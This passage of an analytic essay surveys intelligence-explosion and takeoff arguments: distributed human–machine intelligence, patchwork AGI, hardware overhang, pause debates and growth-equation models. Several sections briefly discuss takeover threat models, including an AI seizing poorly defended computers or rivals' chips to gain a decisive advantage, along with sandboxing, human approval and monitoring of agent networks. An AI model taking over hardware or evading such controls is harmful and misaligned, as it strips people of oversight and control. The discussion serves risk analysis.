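In another version of the distributed model, people and computers share the thinking. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work. He had timed his own working day and found that he spent about 85 percent of his thinking time on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. The two would remain separate and work together through screens, keyboards and shared programs. Licklider expected the arrangement to be temporary and conceded that machines alone might eventually do most of the thinking.

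Ray Kurzweil wants to join people and machines physically. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that tiny machines in the brain would connect people's neurons to computers, and that the artificial part of human intelligence would then grow exponentially until it far exceeded the biological part. He dated the singularity to 2045. In this account people become the superintelligence, so they don't lose control to superintelligent machines. But the merger could come too late to keep people in control if software improved as quickly as defenders of the explosion account expect. A developer can copy a better program onto thousands of computers in minutes, while a brain implant requires medical trials and surgery.

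Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, applies the idea to society as a whole. His "global brain" is the network of all the people on Earth, their computers and the connections between them, with messages acting as nerve signals. People use helpful links more often and neglect the others, so the network can learn without anyone directing it. This doesn't require implants or any single superintelligent machine. But people are the slowest parts of the network, and they limit how much it can speed up unless the machines begin to pass work among themselves.

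In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) treat such machines as part of the network. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was.

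They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Roles and rules would keep these groups working, as a court can function whoever the judge is.

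Their main experimental evidence comes from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers found that this reasoning resembled a debate, in which different points of view were questioned, checked and reconciled. By encouraging this behaviour, they showed that it helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also developed more of it on their own.

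These findings are about debates inside a single model, and a company could run millions of such debates on its own servers without sharing the results. So the study supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but provides little evidence about whether many organisations will share in the gains. Evans and colleagues call the idea of one giant mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong", which is a much stronger claim than their evidence supports. They also cite Kurzweil's book for that idea, although his singularity is a merger of people and machines.

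The human share of the work could shrink, which is a weakness in all these accounts. People would still have real power if they set goals for thousands of agents, but very little if they approved decisions they no longer understood, even if the combined system counted as partly human.

### General ability from many systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence has to be an agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents, designing circuits or helping engineers develop new services. No service would need goals beyond finishing its current task. Improvement could still feed on itself, because better development tools would produce better services, including better development tools.

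*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. In its example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

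Cost is the main reason to expect a patchwork. The strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet the demand. Standard ways for agents to communicate make it easier to combine them. People can also be part of the patchwork, for instance by doing physical tasks, although Tomašev and colleagues regard a patchwork that includes people as a weaker kind of AGI.

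The cost argument is convincing for ordinary work. A company has no reason to pay for the world's best model to sort its invoices. But the best model may be worth its price for the hardest research, and research drives an intelligence explosion. The case for a patchwork also weakens as single systems improve. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, the longest software tasks most models could manage took a person under three hours. By May 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that limit at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, based on tasks it would complete half the time.

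A patchwork of agents does not guarantee that power will be spread out, either. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may all be copies of one underlying model, which would make coordination easier. The network would then also depend on whichever company owned the model, however diverse it seemed. Drexler's services raise the same problem, because thousands of separate services could run in one company's data centres.

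A patchwork could develop gradually or suddenly. Skills could accumulate slowly across the network, or somebody could introduce a much better coordinating program, like agent A in the example, and the existing agents could suddenly accomplish far more together. That discontinuity would resemble a hardware overhang, with unused skills in place of unused chips.

### How chips and factories bring in more actors

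Forethought gives a more concrete reason to expect many participants. It considers who would have control in each of the three kinds of explosion described earlier, and how likely progress would be to accelerate in each.

| What AI improves | Longest delay | Who has control | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About three months to train a new model | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States | About 50% |
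| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip industries in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | Also mining, construction and energy industries, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states | About 90% |

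The percentages, which Forethought calls very rough, assume that AI has already automated the work in question and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They increase down the table because each row adds another feedback loop, and because it is easier to build more factories than to come up with more ideas. If a robot workforce can build everything it needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Forethought therefore considers the kind of explosion that involves the most countries and companies the most likely to accelerate.

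But the software loop would probably start first. AI research is done entirely on computers, and laboratories already have the data and access they need to automate it. Forethought describes three possible scenarios. In the gradual scenario, better software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, which begins at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up as new factories are built. In the bumpy scenario, software improvements multiply effective compute about a thousandfold before running out, and a slower industrial expansion follows. In the rapid scenario, the software gains are at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips.

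The two scenarios differ greatly in how much they concentrate power. In the gradual scenario, chip makers and energy producers are essential from the start, and an AI company has to share its gains with them. In the rapid scenario, a single company could have a huge lead in AI before it needed a new factory. Its suppliers could still refuse to cooperate, but they would be bargaining with something much more capable than themselves. Even in the gradual scenario, a supplier that has influence over AI may not have strong AI of its own. For example, a firm that makes machines for chip factories can withhold them, but it can't use them to do AI research.

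### Whether a small lead compounds

Defenders of the explosion account reply that a small group can still overtake everybody else if it grows faster. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, the faster-growing system eventually wins however far behind it starts. For example, if a project's research ability doubled every month while the rest of the world barely grew, it would catch up in under seven months from a hundredth of the world's ability, or in about twenty months from a millionth.

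This calculation assumes that the project can grow alone. Hanson objected that people can always find a model in which something explodes, and that such a model is little evidence about whether the explosion will happen. A growing project would need to buy things from the rest of the world, which would enrich its suppliers, and its ideas would leak. He thought leaks explained why the gains from farming and industry were shared more evenly than those from some earlier innovations. By contrast, no trace seems to remain of any competitors to the first form of life.

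Leaks help the followers less when progress is fast. Suppose rivals can copy every advance three months after the leader makes it. If AI ability doubles once a year, the leader is never more than 1.19 times as capable as its rivals, but if it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. The gap would stay small only if copying sped up along with research. That might happen, since rivals could use AI systems to work out what the leader had done. But the leader could also stop selling access to its best systems, leaving rivals with much less to study.

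Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could also keep its lead by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet and preventing other AIs from using them. Any number of people can use the same good idea, but this advantage would come from control of hardware, so publishing the leader's algorithms would not remove it.

Hanson's answer is therefore strongest when AI depends on many small improvements and on goods that one company can't make for itself, and weakest when a laboratory can test its own ideas, run its own researchers and keep the results secret. Current laboratories are somewhere in between, and data on how quickly rivals catch up is more useful than another example from the history of tools.

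### Smooth growth that is too fast for institutions

Even if no single project wins, a gradual takeoff could still happen too fast for governments and companies to respond. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Tom Davidson put numbers on this possibility in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the point when it could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years, 25 percent that it would last less than one year and 10 percent that it would last less than three months. He said these figures were still in flux, especially the last one.

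Christiano's view offers some reassurance, because weaker AI systems would cause visible changes before superintelligence arrived. People would have practice dealing with them and good reason to take the next systems seriously. But this warning would help only if institutions could act on it in time, and even in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy could double within a single year soon after its first four-year doubling.

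Another reply is to speed up the institutions. Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into rules and organisations for AI agents as into the agents themselves. They suggest, for example, that a labour department could use its own AI to check whether a company's hiring algorithm discriminates. Such systems could work as fast as the ones they monitored, but governments would have to build them before the takeoff was far advanced. The government's systems would need monitoring too, so Evans and colleagues propose that different branches of government and the private sector should use their AI systems to monitor each other.

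Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade in markets cut off from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, with human approval required before their actions affect the outside world. They admit that if combining agents took almost no effort, the network could grow complex faster than anyone could build these protections. A distributed system is also harder to monitor than a laboratory, and there may be no single moment when it becomes generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new combinations produce new abilities. If something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which of the many developers, owners and users is responsible. Human approval would give people time to check the agents' actions, but it would also slow the agents down, so companies in a close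 race would be tempted to do without it.

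## The argument that existing hardware makes a sudden leap possible

A self-improving laboratory and an economy of cooperating firms both need time to grow, but the hardware overhang account relies on growth that the chip industry has already achieved. When somebody finds the right program, the computers that can run it will already be in use for other work.

### Waiting for cheap computers

The hardware overhang argument developed from a simpler forecast that AI would arrive once computers as powerful as the brain became cheap. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about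 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec, a roboticist, expected software to keep up with hardware because it had done so in robotics, where vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

He thought the largest supercomputers would exceed the brain's computing power by about 2008, but that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected AI to arrive only when computing power equal to a brain's cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. At that price, $20 million would buy the power of 20,000 brains, so his forecast already implied a large overhang.

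The size of the leap would depend on whose computers set the pace of research, which Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed. Hanson asked whether progress followed the computer of the median researcher or the most powerful one available to anybody in AI. If it follows the median machine, much more powerful computers are already available when the breakthrough comes, but if it follows the most powerful one, there is little extra computing power to use.

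Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that brain-scale hardware cost $10 million and expected the price to halve every four years. He considered the most critical bottleneck to be a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He also expected that ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine would roughly match all the world's computer scientists. The later the theory arrives, the less those copies would cost. At his projected prices, they would cost about $3 billion if the first machine appeared in 2005, but about $3 million if it appeared in 2045.

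Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were already powerful enough for AI. McCarthy believed AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, there has been a hardware overhang since the 1970s.

### Early and smooth, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) summarises a forecast by Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge that hardware more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) notes that critics usually attack the second step, because having fast computers doesn't mean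 knowing how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

They then asked what would follow if either hardware or software turned out to be the last missing piece.

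If hardware is the last thing needed for human-level AI, researchers already know roughly what to do and are waiting for a big enough computer. The first human-level AI therefore runs on the largest machine anyone can afford, and its makers have almost no computing power left for a second copy. More AI requires more chips, so the intelligence explosion at first goes only as fast as the industry can make them.

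The argument assumes that computers become powerful enough to run advanced AI years before researchers work out how to write the software. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so once the software exists, the budget that would have paid for one copy at the start pays for many copies, or for one much faster or larger system. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a ten-year wait provides 32 copies for the price of one, and a twenty-year wait about a thousand.

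Shulman and Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly smooth singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg added that a late, smooth singularity was hard to argue for coherently.

The reasoning about spare hardware is sound, but the date AI arrives is a poor measure of how much spare hardware there will be. That depends on how long sufficient hardware exists before sufficient software does. AI could arrive late because it needs far more computing than Moravec estimated, or because chips stop improving. In either case there would be little spare hardware, so a late singularity could be smooth. An early one could also be sharp if human-level AI needed much less computing than people had assumed and the hardware had been sufficient all along.

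The explanation for why software might arrive late also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion once it does. Sandberg argued that AI research has serial bottlenecks, because some insights can't be hurried and researchers have to wait for one experiment before designing another. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher would have the same difficulty, and running them faster would shorten the thinking but not the experiments. If AI research barely sped up, the overhang would cause a jump in the amount of AI labour without causing an intelligence explosion, though even a thousand new workers would still matter a great deal to the economy or to an army.

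Solomonoff was more hopeful about the gains from adding hardware. He thought that scientists are held back by having to communicate in words, while the parts of one big machine could share everything they knew, so doubling the hardware would more than double the scientific output.

### Where the spare capacity could be

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* counts as overhang any hardware that people can divert to powerful AI once the software exists, including hardware already in use. Moravec's supercomputers, for example, would have been running physics simulations that their owners could have stopped. Ownership limits this kind of overhang, because whoever discovers the software has to own the machines, rent them or take them, and rents would rise quickly once other people understood what the machines could do.

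Training a system takes much more computation than running it, as Solomonoff noticed in 1985, so the hardware used for training is another reserve. Moravec imagined factory computers with a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor, which would do the learning once and pass on the results. When such a computer finished training, it could run a thousand robot minds itself.

The difference between the hardware needed to train an AI and to run it undermines Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a hardware limit would make the transition gradual. They assumed that, under such a limit, the first AI would need nearly all the available hardware to run. Developers may instead need all of it for training and only a small part to run the trained AI. They could then start many copies as soon as training finished, even though they had been short of hardware until then.

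The last kind of overhang comes from inefficient algorithms. Even if every chip in the world were fully in use, better algorithms could get a thousand times more out of the same hardware. Nobody can measure this overhang in advance, because its size depends on algorithms that haven't been found.

### Twenty million researchers

For the divertible kind, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They divided the company's inference capacity, 10^13 tokens a day, by 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day. The table shows the result across their margin of error, which is tenfold in either direction. The last column shows what would be left for research if the company kept nine-tenths of its capacity for customers.

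| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers, using all inference capacity | Researchers, using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 |

The assumption that running costs would stay at today's level may be wrong. Today's systems cannot fully replace researchers, and the benchmark figure measures how much they wrote in a run, not how much they achieved. A system that could do the job might be larger or think for much longer before each step. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

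The estimate leaves a large margin for error, though. An AI researcher-day would have to cost 4,000 times as much as assumed for the automated workforce to be as small as a human staff of 5,000.

Experiments are a bigger problem, because the calculation includes no chips for testing ideas. The 10^13 tokens cover only thinking, reading and writing code. If 20 million researchers shared the experimental hardware that 5,000 use now, each would have one four-thousandth as much. The company could move some chips from thinking to testing, but then it would have fewer researchers. So the figure is good evidence that a developer could have an enormous amount of AI labour at once, but much weaker evidence about how fast that labour would improve AI.

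### A brain-like program on a gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) goes much further, guessing that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. That is about the thousand-dollar brain that Moravec predicted for the 2020s. Byrnes thinks large language models (LLMs), which get most of their ability from imitating human text, will never reach superintelligence. He expects a different method, closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, to get there with very little computing power.

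Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brain design have learned to farm, do science and run companies. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet.

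Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. This would not require self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, progress would be fast because recalcitrance is low, even if the design effort stayed the same. By then there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

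People who expect gradual progress reply that if such a valuable method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, and offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come years earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might be short and still very hard to find. This is a fair answer to the claim that the method can't exist, but it gives no reason to think that the final steps would be quick, because researchers can also spend years improving a simple idea.

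The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes that objection in a reply to the post. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet developers needed many years to get them to their present level. He expects an inefficient version of any brain-like method to come first. Someone with a much bigger cluster would use the method to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early version with LLMs, which would make the method's arrival less abrupt.

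Greenblatt suggests that the method might start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of current algorithms triples each year. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than six years. Closing it within Byrnes's two years would require efficiency to rise about 32-fold a year.

They also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes cites it as a system that took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human and very little to improve further. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing. How quickly a new method could get that much more computing depends on how much it uses at first. If the first skilled version runs on one graphics card, its makers can rent 300 cards the same day, but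 if it already fills the largest data centre in the world, they have to wait for more to be built. With computing per dollar growing 1.5 times a year and investment 2.5 times, a 300-fold increase takes more than four years.

Greenblatt's position seems more likely, because developers with huge clusters have good reason to try a promising method before it is efficient. But he also notes that the data centres built for LLMs might still be available for the new method. If so, an inefficient version could go from a small demonstration to a very large system without any new construction. Investment in those data centres would then enlarge the leap for the first big company to succeed, even though it makes a lone discoverer less likely to win.

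Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system, yet he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage. The first AI to take over other people's chips would become better at taking over more of them. If the contest lasted only a few weeks, wide access to hardware wouldn't protect anybody.

He also assumes that LLMs will remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. That already looks doubtful. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If LLMs find the new method, the overhang becomes one stage of an intelligence explosion already under way.

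### Chips that are already busy

The usual objection to this argument is that AI developers already use every chip they can get. In 1998 Moravec could assume that the best computers were doing something other than AI. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are now spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* treats a recent chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause in AI development would not end in a sharp jump.

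A shortage does show that few chips are idle. But many of the busy ones are answering customers' questions, and a company could reassign them to research by changing what they run. It would lose revenue that it might need to pay for its next data centre, so it probably wouldn't divert every chip, but the table above shows that a tenth would be more than enough. A company that rents its chips or has promised capacity to its customers would have less freedom.

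A chip shortage is also weak evidence that current algorithms are efficient. People want chips for what they can do with current software. If a new program did a hundred times as much with each chip, the existing supply would immediately contain a large reserve of computing power. The shortage is a stronger objection to the idea that this reserve has gone unnoticed. With so much money and hardware already going into AI, developers are likely to test new methods early and on a large scale, so gains should come in smaller steps.

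### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

The argument matters for proposals to pause AI development. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates the worry with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban on improving AI, during which hardware keeps getting better. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train with far more computing than before, and AI improves extremely fast, or jumps, until it is back on its old trend. The article finds no precedent in other technologies. A reader objects in a comment that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not AI development stops.

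One reply to the forum post illustrates the worry with three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. After a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. This is far more than the factor of 3.4 that three years of cheaper computing would give at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate. The total depends on what else continues during the pause.

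| What continues during a three-year pause | Effective compute available at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Computing gets cheaper | 3.4 times |
| Computing gets cheaper and investment in hardware grows | 53 times |
| Both of these, and algorithms improve | About 1,400 times |

*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, describes a case close to the last row. It warns that temporarily banning only large training runs, while algorithms and hardware keep improving, could end in extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. But an actual pause would probably also reduce investment in new chips, since some of that money comes from people who expect to train larger models on them.

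Developers might also be unable to use all the new hardware at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a laboratory that resumes work catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. Catching up is easier if progress comes mostly from buying more chips, and harder if developers need to learn from each AI system before they can build the next.

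Even if laboratories caught up completely after a pause, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without one. The harm would have to come from the speed of the change, or from a different company or country taking the lead. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people often fail to say whether they mean that a pause would do more harm than good or only that it would help less than its supporters think. An overhang that uses up part of the time gained supports the weaker claim. To show that a pause would do more harm than good, one must also show that a few years of very fast progress would be worse than a longer period of fast progress that starts sooner.

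Some people went further and argued for developing AI as quickly as possible, so that the best systems would always need most of the world's computing power, leaving no large reserve for a single discovery to exploit. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, rejects this as suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. Racing also increases demand for chips, which adds to the stock of hardware it is supposed to use up. Even if all that hardware were in use, a better algorithm could still get much more out of it.

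A pause that also limited chip production would leave a much smaller reserve. In 2010, Sandberg considered the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law if AI stalled while hardware improved, but he doubted anybody would want to do it. If Byrnes is right, it is too late for that because there are already enough chips. A ban on large training runs would not affect the researchers who worry him most, who experiment with small models and publish their results openly.

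## What mathematical models of takeoff show

The speed of research by millions of AI researchers would depend on more than having enough chips to run them, because discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate each other's work. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion represent these two main obstacles with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth.

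### The growth equation

The version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour.

The term E^λ gives the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because some of them repeat work or wait for one another.

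The term A^(1−β) represents how past discoveries affect new ones. If β is 0, the term is simply A, and a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the term equals 1, and the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Whenever β is positive, steady percentage growth needs more and more researchers. In Jones's theory, the extra researchers come from a growing population.

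Full automation makes the labour depend on the software. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more of them. If it makes training more efficient instead, the developer gets a more capable researcher and not an extra one. They assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in numbers, and admit that this is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k depends on how many chips the developer has. Putting kA in place of E gives

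dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ, with φ equal to 1+λ−β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so this condition is the same as r being greater than 1.

- If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, and progress gradually fades.
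- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

The chips affect only k, which does not appear in r. In this model, a hardware overhang makes progress faster from the start, but it can't make a fading process accelerate.

### Ten times faster in seventeen months

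Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone. Since λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6 and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued, A would become infinite after about 19 months.

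The outcome is very sensitive to λ. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 116% | – | Never |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | – | Never |
| 1.10 | 1.09 | 94% | 130 billion-fold | 5.6 years |
| 1.20 | 1.19 | 88% | 180,000-fold | 2.7 years |
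| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.80 | 1.78 | 58% | 18-fold | 10 months |

An r just above 1 therefore isn't enough for an intelligence explosion in practice. Software would have to improve by a factor of 130 billion before progress became ten times as fast, and it might well reach its limits first. Chan and colleagues agree that such limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

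The λ in their example is also surprisingly high. In Jones's theory, λ is at most 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way, whereas a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. One possible reason is that computing power was growing quickly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. If β were also low enough to keep r at 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months. Plausible-looking numbers can therefore produce a dramatic acceleration, but a modest correction to one of them could remove it.

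### How long each round takes

Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains an even simpler model of an explosion. In it, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster. Because they run on those computers, each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings ends after four years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses this series to separate how much each round of improvement adds from how long the round takes, which he calls the generation time. The growth equation has no generation time, because in it each gain contributes to the next one immediately. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with research. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps about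 a tenth of a second apart, which is how long the sound takes to travel back to the microphone.

Whether growth is continuous or happens in steps makes a large difference. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gains take effect only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. That is still faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date.

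Ord proves that a process that runs in rounds has a finite-time singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite number, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. The total gain over those rounds must also be infinite, or A would never pass a certain level.

| Generation times | Gain in each round | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Grows as fast as you like | No |
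| 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on | Grows as fast as you like | No |
| Halve every round | One unit every round | Yes |
| Halve every round | Halves every round | No |

In the second row, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but they shrink too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years. In the third row, infinitely many rounds fit into two years if the first takes one, so a modest fixed gain per round is enough to produce a singularity. Solomonoff's series has a singularity for the same reason.

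These conditions cast doubt on the last part of the 17-month example. Its ninth doubling takes about 16 days, and the equation then reaches infinity in less than two months. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, this whole period would be shorter than a single run. But Ord notes that rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, while improving its main training takes months and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. The quick methods improve only a small part of the system, though, and he expects each of them to run out of gains unless the slower parts improve too.

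He therefore thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, and suggests an explosion in stages. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once generations reach their minimum length. It levels off as the system approaches some limit. This path has no finite-time singularity, but a machine-speed stage ten times as fast as today's progress would still be an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

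Ord's class of growth between exponential growth and a singularity also has a continuous example, dA/dt = A log(A), which could describe a group of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the group grows. Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. The equation describes a narrow case, and a little duplicated work would slow it to ordinary growth. But if the rounds have a minimum length, growth of this general kind is the normal result whenever returns are high.

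### Too many researchers at once

The 17-month example starts at today's pace of progress, so it leaves out the jump in research labour when automation arrives. Going from a human staff of 5,000 to the 20 million AI researchers estimated for OpenAI would be a 4,000-fold increase. With λ at 1.40, under the equation, progress would be 110,000 times as fast, so a year's work would take less than five minutes. Even with λ at 0.5, it would be 63 times as fast.

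The first of those figures is not credible, because the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some discoveries have to come before others. In *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that this limit could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Chan and colleagues cite his work as a reason to doubt that the usual growth models still apply to extremely large amounts of research labour.

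In an extreme case, extra AI researchers would contribute nothing beyond a certain number. Once a laboratory reached that number, E^λ would stop rising, and the percentage growth rate would fall as the software improved. With β at 1.01, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last, however high r had been. A real limit would probably set in more gradually. It would also apply mainly to the number of copies, so software that made each researcher faster or more capable could still help, at least until the researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments.

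This weakens the hardware overhang account more than the intelligence explosion account. An overhang mainly supplies more copies of an AI system, and additional copies may contribute little once there are very many. In the explosion account, a laboratory improves its AI researchers between rounds, so its progress depends less on how many it has.

### The weakest link in the loop

The growth equation uses one number for the whole path from better software to faster research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide that path into links that researchers could measure separately. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent.

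In the core loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities of these two effects gives the strength of the loop. Existing algorithms can also directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and this direct effect adds another term. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. This agrees with the growth equation, where the direct effect is 1−β and the loop has strength λ.

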